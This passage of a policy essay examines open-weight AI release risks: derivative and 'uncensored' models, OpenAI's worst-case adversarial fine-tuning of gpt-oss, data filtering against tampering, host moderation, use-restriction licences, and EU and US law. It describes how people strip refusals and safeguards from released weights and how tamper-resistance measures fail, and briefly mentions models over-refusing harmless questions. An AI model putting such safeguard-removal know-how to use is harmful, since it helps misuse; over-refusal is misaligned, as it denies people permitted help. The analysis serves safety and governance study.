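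It's also uncertain whether the policy stands. The document was gone from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, a day after it appeared, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) that relies on copies saved by readers. DeepSeek may be correcting the text or reconsidering the policy.

### When a rival's release loosens the rules

OpenAI has a more explicit provision for what to do when a competitor is less careful. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards it needs before deploying a model with dangerous capabilities. Under the second version, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates to 15 April 2025, OpenAI may adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk for everyone and reduce the benefit of its own safeguards.

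Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's policy is stricter than DeepSeek's tiers in some ways. DeepSeek's requirements fall automatically when a rival publishes a stronger model, and nobody has to announce that a model has moved from L2 to L1, whereas OpenAI has to make a deliberate choice and defend it in public. But DeepSeek's red lines are fixed, while OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival depends on how strong the rival's safeguards are. If a competitor's safeguards rate 5 out of 10, OpenAI has to stay above 5, but if another competitor releases a similar system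 with safeguards that rate 2, the minimum falls to just above 2. OpenAI's condition about overall risk doesn't prevent this, because it too is based on how much one change would add to existing risk.

The same reasoning appears in rules about theft. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), one developer's policy, requires strong protection for unreleased weights but exempts models that are less capable than an open-weight model already available. Guarding a model closely makes little sense when thieves can download a better one for free. Still, under a rule like this, the release of Kimi K3 would have reduced the protection required for many weaker models, and a later, stronger release would reduce it again.

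Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers and found that a company that adopted the best existing practice in every area would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Developers sometimes tighten their rules together. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make open release safer. It also reports that OpenAI paused training internal models to meet its safety standards. Kimi K3 had been public for months by then, so a permissive release does not force every other developer to relax its standards.

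A developer could stop its standard from drifting by comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. Over time, though, it would withhold models weaker than ones anybody could download, giving up their benefits while preventing little harm. A shared limit on the total risk would avoid this problem. In the example with five developers, a limit of 2 per cent would allow four releases and block the fifth. Someone would have to estimate the total risk and have the power to enforce the limit. The fifth developer would also object that its model added no more risk than any of the previous four.

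## Fine-tuned and derivative models as further decisions

Anyone with a model's weights can change them and publish the result, so a count of developers leaves out most of the people who can act on a release. People have done this hundreds of thousands of times on Hugging Face.

### Families of models

*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories, the pages where people post models, on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. A large share of these models descend from a few base models. According to later Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research, Alibaba's Qwen family had 151,448 derivatives, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined, and Google's models had 82,506. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026.

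Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. Much of the gap between Alibaba's figure and Hugging Face's probably comes from what counts as a derivative.

The number of derivatives differs from the number of people or groups who decide to make them. Some accounts post thousands of models, and many derivatives are just compressed copies for smaller machines. About half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. But nobody can count the versions that people modify and keep private.

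In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed the family trees of 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants across five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those eighteen, so whoever made those two versions shaped most of the family.

About 15 per cent of the fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms too. Gemma derivatives that change licence most often switch to the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which has such conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that some of these changes break the original agreement. Many newer models have few conditions that a derivative could break.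 eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports that 81 per cent of 178 large Chinese models released in 2026 already used the Apache or MIT licence.

Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. A derivative's model card, which should explain its uses and risks, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated. People who download a model several steps from the original may therefore know little about what has changed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models at least two modifications away from their base.

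### How far the barrier falls

Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but changing one can cost very little. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens. The fine-tuning took two chips about 17 hours. At the same speed, the original training would have taken those chips three and a half years. Even at the rental price Cruz gives for newer chips, the fine-tuning would have cost about $200.

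Fine-tuning costs more for larger models and more ambitious changes. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume that a serious attempt to make OpenAI's gpt-oss more dangerous might use over a million dollars' worth of computing. That is too much for most hobbyists, but many companies and governments that could not train such a model themselves could easily afford it.

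Counting decisions about fine-tuned and derivative models raises N in the one-of-N model from about a dozen developers to thousands of people or more. Consider a step with V* = −4, so plainly harmful that only about one decider in 32,000 would misjudge it. With twelve independent deciders, the chance that at least one takes the step is about 0.04 per cent. With 10,000 it is 27 per cent, and with 100,000 it is 96 per cent. Deliberate misuse would add to this risk.

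### Choices the developer does not make

After a release, other people decide whether to keep the safeguards, what else to teach the model, what to connect it to and whether to publish the result.

People can remove the safeguards from released weights, and many do. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards, posted between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original "uncensored" models and 8,164 were compressed copies. A 2025 study had profiled 8,608 uncensored models. The 12,360 repositories are less than half a per cent of everything on the site, but the number of originals published each month rose from about 89 before November 2025 to about 338 afterwards. Petropoulos and colleagues mention hundreds of uncensored versions of gpt-oss alone.

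At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61 per cent of those accounts published only one, so a developer can't prevent this by persuading a few prolific people to stop.

Some people who want an uncensored model mean no harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 publicly available applications that used or recommended one, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate uses, and many were general chatbots or tools for processing documents. These proportions are rough because 10a Labs used an AI model to sort the applications and did not check its accuracy.

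Adding specialist data is a different decision because it can give a model new abilities. A company that trains a model to find flaws in its own software may also produce a better tool for attacking other people's. Wallace and colleagues recognise that training for harmless purposes can produce dangerous skills as a by-product. Such unintended harm fits the unilateralist's curse more closely than deliberate misuse does.

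Connecting a model to tools changes what it can do, even though its weights stay the same. With a search engine, it can look up facts it never learned, and with access to a computer, it can carry out plans it could otherwise only describe.

Publishing a modified model saves everyone else the work of making it. The people who publish it are often not the ones who modified it. 10a Labs found that only 24 per cent of the accounts producing uncensored models also repackaged them. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, which can remain available after the host removes the original.

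A dangerous model can result from several decisions that each looked reasonable. One person might train a model on chemistry to help students, another might remove its refusals because it keeps declining harmless questions, and a third might shrink it to fit on a laptop. None of them has to consider whether the resulting model should exist. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that long supply chains like this also make it hard to say who is accountable for harm.

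### The worst likely derivative

A developer deciding whether to release a model should consider the effects of the versions other people will make as well as those of the original. Suppose the original would do 10 units of good, but one possible derivative would do 100 units of harm. A thousand people could make and publish that derivative, and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 63 per cent, so the expected harm is about 63 units, far more than the 10 units of good.

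The developer should also count good derivatives. If they would add another 60 units of good, the release would do slightly more good than harm overall. For the bad derivative, the developer should count only the marginal risk, weighted by how likely someone is to make it. Judging every model by its worst imaginable derivative would rule out almost any release.

The behavior of fine-tuned and derivative models is harder to estimate than that of the original model. Developers will therefore make larger errors about it, which makes it more likely that at least one of them wrongly judges a harmful release to be safe.

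### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the worst likely derivative itself. Other developers had typically reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this tests only the version the developer releases.

OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good computing infrastructure, specialist data and a budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. In this role, they produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept all of these versions private.

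The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" danger threshold, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.

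Extra training in cybersecurity made little difference. The modified model still scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either area.

OpenAI's researchers asked the right question in the assessment, and they were probably better at this kind of training than nearly any attacker would be. They did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison may even have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added. But they acknowledged that their specialist data was limited and that the tools they gave the model were fairly simple, and a later attacker might improve on both.

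Attackers can also wait for better methods. OpenAI tested what people could do with gpt-oss using the methods of 2025, but the weights will still be available when those methods improve. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that developers specify an attacker's time horizon before testing, along with skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure and money. Because nobody can recall released weights, a test that assumes a patient attacker would be more informative than one that assumes a rich attacker in a hurry.

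Wallace and colleagues also recognise that a series of open releases can ratchet up risk, and say that developers should consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

### What people gain from derivatives

Much of the benefit of releasing a model also comes from the freedom to modify it. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Hugging Face describes governments adapting open models to local data and laws, and scientists using them to study proteins and search for new drugs.

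Derivatives can also serve languages that a base model handles badly, although Laufer and colleagues found from model family trees that derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parents and drift towards English. Still, one person is enough to publish a very useful derivative, just as one person is enough to publish a harmful one. A single good model in a neglected language can serve everyone who speaks it, however many English models there are.

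Modifying a model can also repair its faults. In 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Wallace and colleagues cite this version as an example of an uncensored model. Removing refusals therefore improves some models, and a count of uncensored models doesn't separate these from dangerous ones. A repaired version doesn't automatically replace the original, because users have to choose to switch.

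### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Ideally, a developer could prevent the worst derivatives and leave people free to make the rest. Most safeguards involve training a model not to use knowledge it still has. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep their models from acquiring the knowledge, by filtering the training text.

The study used biological threats as its test case. Software searched the training text for suspicious terms, and the strictest filter removed every document with at least two of them, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A gentler version used a second program to identify flagged documents that were harmless and keep them in the final stage of training. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

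The filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject in the harder of two question formats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about that subject, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for instance through a search tool. Combining filtering with other safeguards helped, though no combination withstood every attack. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole fields of science, but not for simple tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests. It may work poorly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

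Lightly filtering training data may achieve little even in a field suited to filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered a model's training text and also, during training, regularly used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for that subject and measured how much medical text the model then needed in fine-tuning to catch up with one trained on unfiltered text.

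| Weights in model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage grows quickly with size, which is encouraging because the models that matter most are far larger. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for filtering alone, which reduced unwanted abilities more in larger language models, up to 1.8 billion weights. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used to train the largest model in the table, and anyone able to fine-tune a model at all could train on that many.

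It is also far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. But Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it answered questions correctly. *TamperBench* (2026) describes such differences as a general problem, because researchers choose different attacks and measures of success, which makes their claims hard to compare. The project ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models to provide a common standard.

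*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) raised a more serious challenge. It re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and concluded that filtering may have contributed little or nothing to the models' measured resistance to tampering. O'Brien and colleagues had made this re-examination possible by publishing the weights, which therefore helped expose a possible weakness in a safeguard meant to make open release safer.

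Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful changes difficult enough that fewer people can make the worst derivative. The original developer can do this best, because it controls the training text and can act before anyone else has a copy. But attackers can choose which model to start from. If eleven developers filter their training text and a twelfth releases an equally capable model without filtering, attackers will download the twelfth developer's model.

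## Hosting platforms and use-restriction licences

Almost everyone who wants an open model, including attackers who want an unfiltered one, usually downloads it from a host, a website that stores models. The largest host, Hugging Face, has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. No developer could persuade that many people one at a time, but a host can apply one rule to the thousands who may each decide to publish a derivative.

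### How hosts moderate models

Moderation is harder for model hosts than for social networks. A moderator can tell whether a photograph breaks the rules by looking at it, but the same model may serve both a researcher and a stalker. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) examined how three hosts deal with this: Hugging Face, the software-sharing site GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators.

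Hugging Face's 2021 terms contained little on moderation beyond the company's right to remove any content it found concerning. Since June 2023 it has published a list of restricted content, which includes malware, sexual material made without the consent of the people shown, and anything that promotes weapons development. Staff also consider where a model came from, how its developer handles it and how people have used it.

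Short of removing a model, a hosting platform can switch off its in-browser demo or make it harder to find. An uploader can also gate a model, so that users must accept its terms and give contact details before downloading. Gorwa and Veale suspect that much of this is "friction theatre", since Hugging Face doesn't verify the details. Meta's gate for Llama 2 was stricter and admitted only people on a list of approved email addresses.

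GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has long hosted hacking tools because security researchers need them. Its malware policy focuses on attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. GitHub was less tolerant of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women, and removed copies in 2019 after users reported them. Gorwa and Veale still found copies there in autumn 2023.

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. By mid-2023 it had banned sexual images of real people and was using software to scan uploaded pictures. Human reviewers checked new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a child, but they relied on uploaders to mark the models, and someone making abusive images has an incentive not to.

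Enforcement is patchy even where the rules are clear. In July 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) described an audit in which the non-profit AI Forensics plainly asked the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face to undress a woman, and seven complied. Only 3 per cent of all the tools it audited had any moderation.

Cyberattack models are harder to define. Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into computers, but removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that it was designed for that. In early October 2026 the company took down a derivative of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found similar models still available a month later, including another GLM-5.3 derivative described as "built for offensive cybersecurity".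 The company did not answer questions about the difference in treatment.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used the resulting model to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. When one student prompted it with harmless tweets, it produced a racial slur and a conspiracy theory about Jews.

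Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online with more warnings and without the browser demo. Staff eventually blocked all access, after looking for a licence or gate that would limit the model to research and finding none. The company had no policy for such cases at the time.

This is about as well as a host can do. Kilcher needed nobody's permission to publish, many researchers thought he shouldn't have, and the host overruled him. But the host couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were also public, so anyone with the hardware could have repeated the fine-tuning.

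### Civitai and the payment companies

Gorwa and Veale suggested in 2023 that outsiders might pressure a reluctant host by interfering with its payments. This happened to Civitai in 2025. Payment companies pressed the site over sexual content, and it tightened its rules on 23 April. In May it lost its card processor anyway, and it banned all models of real people.

That ban affected a large part of the site. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 Civitai models and add-ons and classed 33,804 of them, about 15 per cent, as imitations of real people. Most such models are LoRA adapters, small files that adjust a base model without replacing it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) attributes their rapid spread mainly to this cheap form of fine-tuning.

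The best measurement of what happened next is in *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026). By the end of May 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin had counted 23,947 image generators on eight hosts advertised for something that at least one major host prohibits or restricts. The count includes copies on different sites. About three-quarters were for sexual content, and more than a third imitated copyrighted characters.

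On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai changed its rules, a large number of these models appeared on CivArchive, a site that indexes models from other hosts and publishes no content policy. They made up almost half of the restricted models that Wang and colleagues dated to April. Of the 8,318 restricted models they found on CivArchive, 997 were gone from Civitai but still available through the archive. New restricted models on Civitai itself barely declined, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

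We can't tell from these figures what share of removed models survived, because they leave out any model that nobody archived. The ban on models of real people gives a rough idea. Investigators later found about 5,000 such models that had moved to Hugging Face, roughly a seventh of the number the earlier survey had found on Civitai. The two counts used different methods, and other models may have gone elsewhere or stayed on people's own machines. Still, the ban seems to have made many of them harder to find while leaving thousands in circulation.

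CivArchive also depends on larger hosts, because it mostly links to files that other sites store. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of those files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Most of the collections had no description, so moderators who rely on user reports were unlikely to hear about them. If Hugging Face deleted these collections, many of the archive's links would stop working, at least until someone uploaded the files again.

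### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stability AI and Runway both helped develop the image generator Stable Diffusion. In October 2022, while Stability was holding back version 1.5 to deal with safety concerns, Runway published the weights on Hugging Face. Stability asked Hugging Face to take them down but then withdrew the request, so the less cautious company's decision stood even though only two companies were in a position to decide.

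In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, a public collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. They recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explaining why. By then the model was almost two years old and a great many people had copies, and other users soon re-uploaded it to the site. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the model can generate child abuse images and still circulates widely.

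Wang and colleagues' count gives some idea of how much people had built on it. Of the restricted models that named their base, 4,812 used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, the second-largest family. Many of these add-ons are older than the withdrawal. None works without a base model, so everyone who uses one has a reason to keep its base available.

GPT-4chan had no such following. Removal probably works best when it happens early and few people depend on the model. A host would have the most trouble removing a dangerous model that is also very useful.

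### Licences that forbid uses

A developer can also release weights under a use-restriction licence, which lets people use and modify the model but forbids listed uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licences as a way for developers to set legally enforceable limits without waiting for legislation. The best-known family is Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which covered Stable Diffusion and the multilingual language model BLOOM.

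One recent RAIL licence forbids, among other things, using a model to predict who will commit a crime or to set insurance prices based on someone's predicted health. A user who does either, or lets someone under their control do so, loses permission to use the model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) compared seven licences and found that almost all had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

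The licence for Stable Diffusion requires anyone who distributes a derivative of the model, or a derivative of that derivative, to include the same use restrictions in their own terms. If one distributor leaves the restrictions out, anyone who gets the model through that distributor may never learn that they existed.

Meta's licence for Llama 2, published in July 2023, works similarly. Users must follow a list of prohibited uses, and anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must pass on the agreement. But several of its terms protect Meta instead of the public. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, nobody may use Llama 2 to improve a rival language model, and anyone who brings a copyright claim against Meta over the model loses the right to use it.

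RAIL licences spread quickly at first, from 0.5 per cent of the models on Hugging Face in late September 2022 to almost 10 per cent four months later. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models and found that about a million had no licence. By May 2025, 12.1 per cent of the models with a licence had one that restricted use, and 61.5 per cent had an ordinary open-source licence such as MIT or Apache. An earlier study had put the share of restricted models above 20 per cent at the end of 2023, so the share may have fallen, although the two studies may have counted differently.

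Leading developers have largely chosen licences without use restrictions. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which has none. OpenAI chose Apache for gpt-oss. McDuff and colleagues list Mistral's models, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi among the prominent families without use clauses. Four-fifths of the large Chinese models released in 2026 came under MIT or Apache. Many open-source programmers welcome this trend because they regard the freedom to run software for any purpose as part of what "open source" means. The trend also means that someone planning a use that some licences forbid can usually pick a strong model without that restriction.

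### Who could sue

In general, only the developer can enforce a licence in court. If a man uses a RAIL-licensed model to make fake nude pictures of a former girlfriend, she has to rely on other laws because she isn't a party to the licence.

Even the developer may have a weak case. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that American copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a training algorithm sets the weights. If a court did find enough human authorship, it would probably still treat the weights as functional, and copyright doesn't cover functional material.

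Copyright applies to anyone who copies a file, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicked "accept" on a gated page has probably made a contract, but someone who downloaded the same file from an archive may not have agreed to anything.

The developer would also have to find out about the misuse. McDuff and colleagues point out that software can detect that a project uses a restricted model but is much worse at showing what the project uses it for. A company that gave its model away has little to gain from an expensive lawsuit over a stranger's conduct, so most violations probably go unpunished.

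### Whether derivatives keep the terms

Most derivative models keep their parent's licence, but those that change it usually choose a more permissive one. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of legal action.

Developers drop these terms much more often when they build models into applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. Projects using a model with a use-restriction licence kept that kind of licence only 0.4 per cent of the time. Across all licences, developers dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application.

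Those numbers measure licensing paperwork, so they may make conduct look worse than it is. A programmer who builds a recipe assistant on Llama and forgets to include Meta's terms has broken the licence without doing anything the use clauses were meant to prevent. Jewitt and colleagues' software could resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts in applications by suggesting a compatible licence, which points to carelessness more than defiance. Even accidental omissions matter, though, because restrictions can't influence users who never see them.

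A hosting platform can make a licence more effective than a court would. Hugging Face's policy allows it to remove content that violates an applicable licence, even if the developer doesn't sue. Gorwa and Veale are unenthusiastic about this approach because the platform has to interpret hundreds of differently worded licences, some of them very vague, when it could write one rule of its own.

### Fewer casual deciders

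In the one-of-N model, hosts and licences mainly reduce N. If a host's rules or a licence deter 9,000 of 10,000 potential publishers, the chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes a clearly harmful derivative (V* = −4) falls from 27 to 3 per cent. Most of the people deterred are casual publishers who won't set up their own server or argue with a moderator. Licences also deter companies with lawyers, which won't ship a product that breaks one.

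The calculation assumes that the rules deter people at random, but the people most likely to persist are those who are surest they are right or who mean harm. One determined person can release the model if just one host permits it.

Hosts can also increase the number of people who can cause a model to be made. In November 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which let users offer a reward for a model they want, even if they could not train it themselves. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most bounties asked for LoRA adapters, which anyone can reuse once they exist.

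The hosts also face a version of the unilateralist's curse, because a harmful model stays available if any one of them keeps it. Suppose there are eight hosts, and each independently misjudges 20 per cent of harmful models and 20 per cent of useful ones. The table compares three ways they could decide.

| Rule | Harmful model stays available somewhere | Useful model disappears from all eight |
|---|---|---|
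| Each host decides for itself | 83% | under 0.001% |
| One host's removal binds them all | under 0.001% | 83% |
| All remove it if at least five of the eight would | 6% | 1% |

Today's hosts are close to the first row. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of the models they have removed and tell each other why. If hosts deleted every model on the shared list, they would move to the second row, where the most easily alarmed host decides for everyone. Requiring several hosts to agree leads to far fewer mistakes of either kind. The gain is smaller if the hosts' errors are correlated, and a ninth host that ignores the list would undo much of it. Small edits to a file change an ordinary fingerprint, so hosts would also need a way to recognise near-copies.

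### Private censors

The strongest objection to relying on hosts is that they are unelected. In 2023 Hugging Face removed models that let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they liked. It cited the underlying software's licence, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Hugging Face first redacted the removal request in its public record. After journalists reported on the case, it partly restored the request and said that it had come from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had been involved. Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar software in 2021, and GitHub apparently refused to remove it worldwide.

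In this case, a use restriction meant to prevent abuse gave a private company grounds to remove political satire. Vague terms make such removals easy, because almost any model that imitates a politician is political.

A host's owner may also have other interests. In 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's demonstration of how to attack Microsoft's email software, which angered security researchers partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) reported growing concern about the site's neutrality. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer and won't require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells more chips when people run more models, so it probably has a commercial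 interest in removing too few of them.

Defenders of moderation can reply that a host, unlike a government, can refuse to store a file but can't stop anyone else from storing it. They can also point to the table, where a useful model almost never disappears when hosts decide separately. Public criticism can also correct a host. GitHub removed youtube-dl, a popular tool for downloading videos, in October 2020 after a complaint from the record industry. After an outcry, it restored the tool and set up a million-dollar fund to defend developers against similar complaints. GitHub also publishes the takedown requests it receives from governments.

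But this reply works only as long as moderation is easy to evade. Closer coordination helps hosts suppress dangerous models, but it also makes their mistakes matter more. A shared list is therefore easiest to justify for a few narrow categories, such as models made to produce child abuse images, where hosts already agree and a mistaken removal would do little harm. For anything broader, hosts would at least need to publish their reasons, let uploaders appeal, and require more than one company to agree before a model is removed everywhere.

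## National law and the most permissive country

Unlike a private company, a government can force a host or a developer to obey, but mostly only within its borders. As Bostrom and colleagues warned, developers who defer to national law therefore leave the decision to the most permissive country, and the unilateralist's curse shifts from developers to states.

That could still be an improvement, because there are fewer states than developers. With twelve independent developers, the one-of-N model gives an 87 per cent chance that someone goes ahead with a harmful release at V* = −1. If only the United States and China had companies capable of the release, and each government decided for all of its companies, the chance would be 29 per cent. But when a government leaves the choice to its companies, as most still do, each company counts as a separate decision-maker again.

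### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It places duties on a model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name, even for free and wherever they are based. Most providers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

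Providers of open-source models don't have to supply the documentation or the information for other companies if they publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and share them. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or makes very large companies ask for permission, so Meta's licence for Llama 2 would fail.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, even if the weights are public. A provider that finds a risk it can't reduce might have to cancel a release, but no official has to approve releases in advance. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, though this does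 little about copies people have already saved.

A threshold based on training compute misses capable models that developers train efficiently. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the threshold, and Covenant-72B took a twentieth of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but the weights may already be public by then.

Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If they can't find out the original figure, they use a third of the threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. At the rental price Cruz gives for B200 chips, that much fine-tuning would cost roughly $6 million. Wallace and colleagues' million-dollar attacker could stay well below that, and someone who only removes a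 model's refusals would need far less. The rule sensibly spares thousands of harmless modifiers the paperwork, but it depends on how much computing a change takes, which has little to do with how dangerous the change is.

Developers can also exclude the European market. If a developer does so clearly, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product there as the provider. European regulators can then hold that company responsible, but people in Europe can still get the model file. A fine would also do little to deter a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in the EU.

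### The United States

No American federal law requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its risk assessments.

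New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature first passed a version that banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. In both states, a large developer must explain how it manages the risk, but it alone decides whether to release a model.

Neither law delayed Kimi K3. According to Fedasiuk (2026) in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, its arrival in July 2026 squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. Amid talk in Washington of a crackdown, an open letter signed by Microsoft and other companies rejected a ban on open weights. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the companies also responded to the accusation that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material.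 They said that every major developer uses distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and they wanted separate legal remedies for actual theft.

An August article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) gives two other reasons for restricting Chinese models. It argues that the Chinese military's use of them threatens Americans, and that their spread among American companies displaces American open-source developers. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States might help with the second problem. It would do very little about mistaken release, because attackers would ignore the ban and the weights would remain available in other countries.

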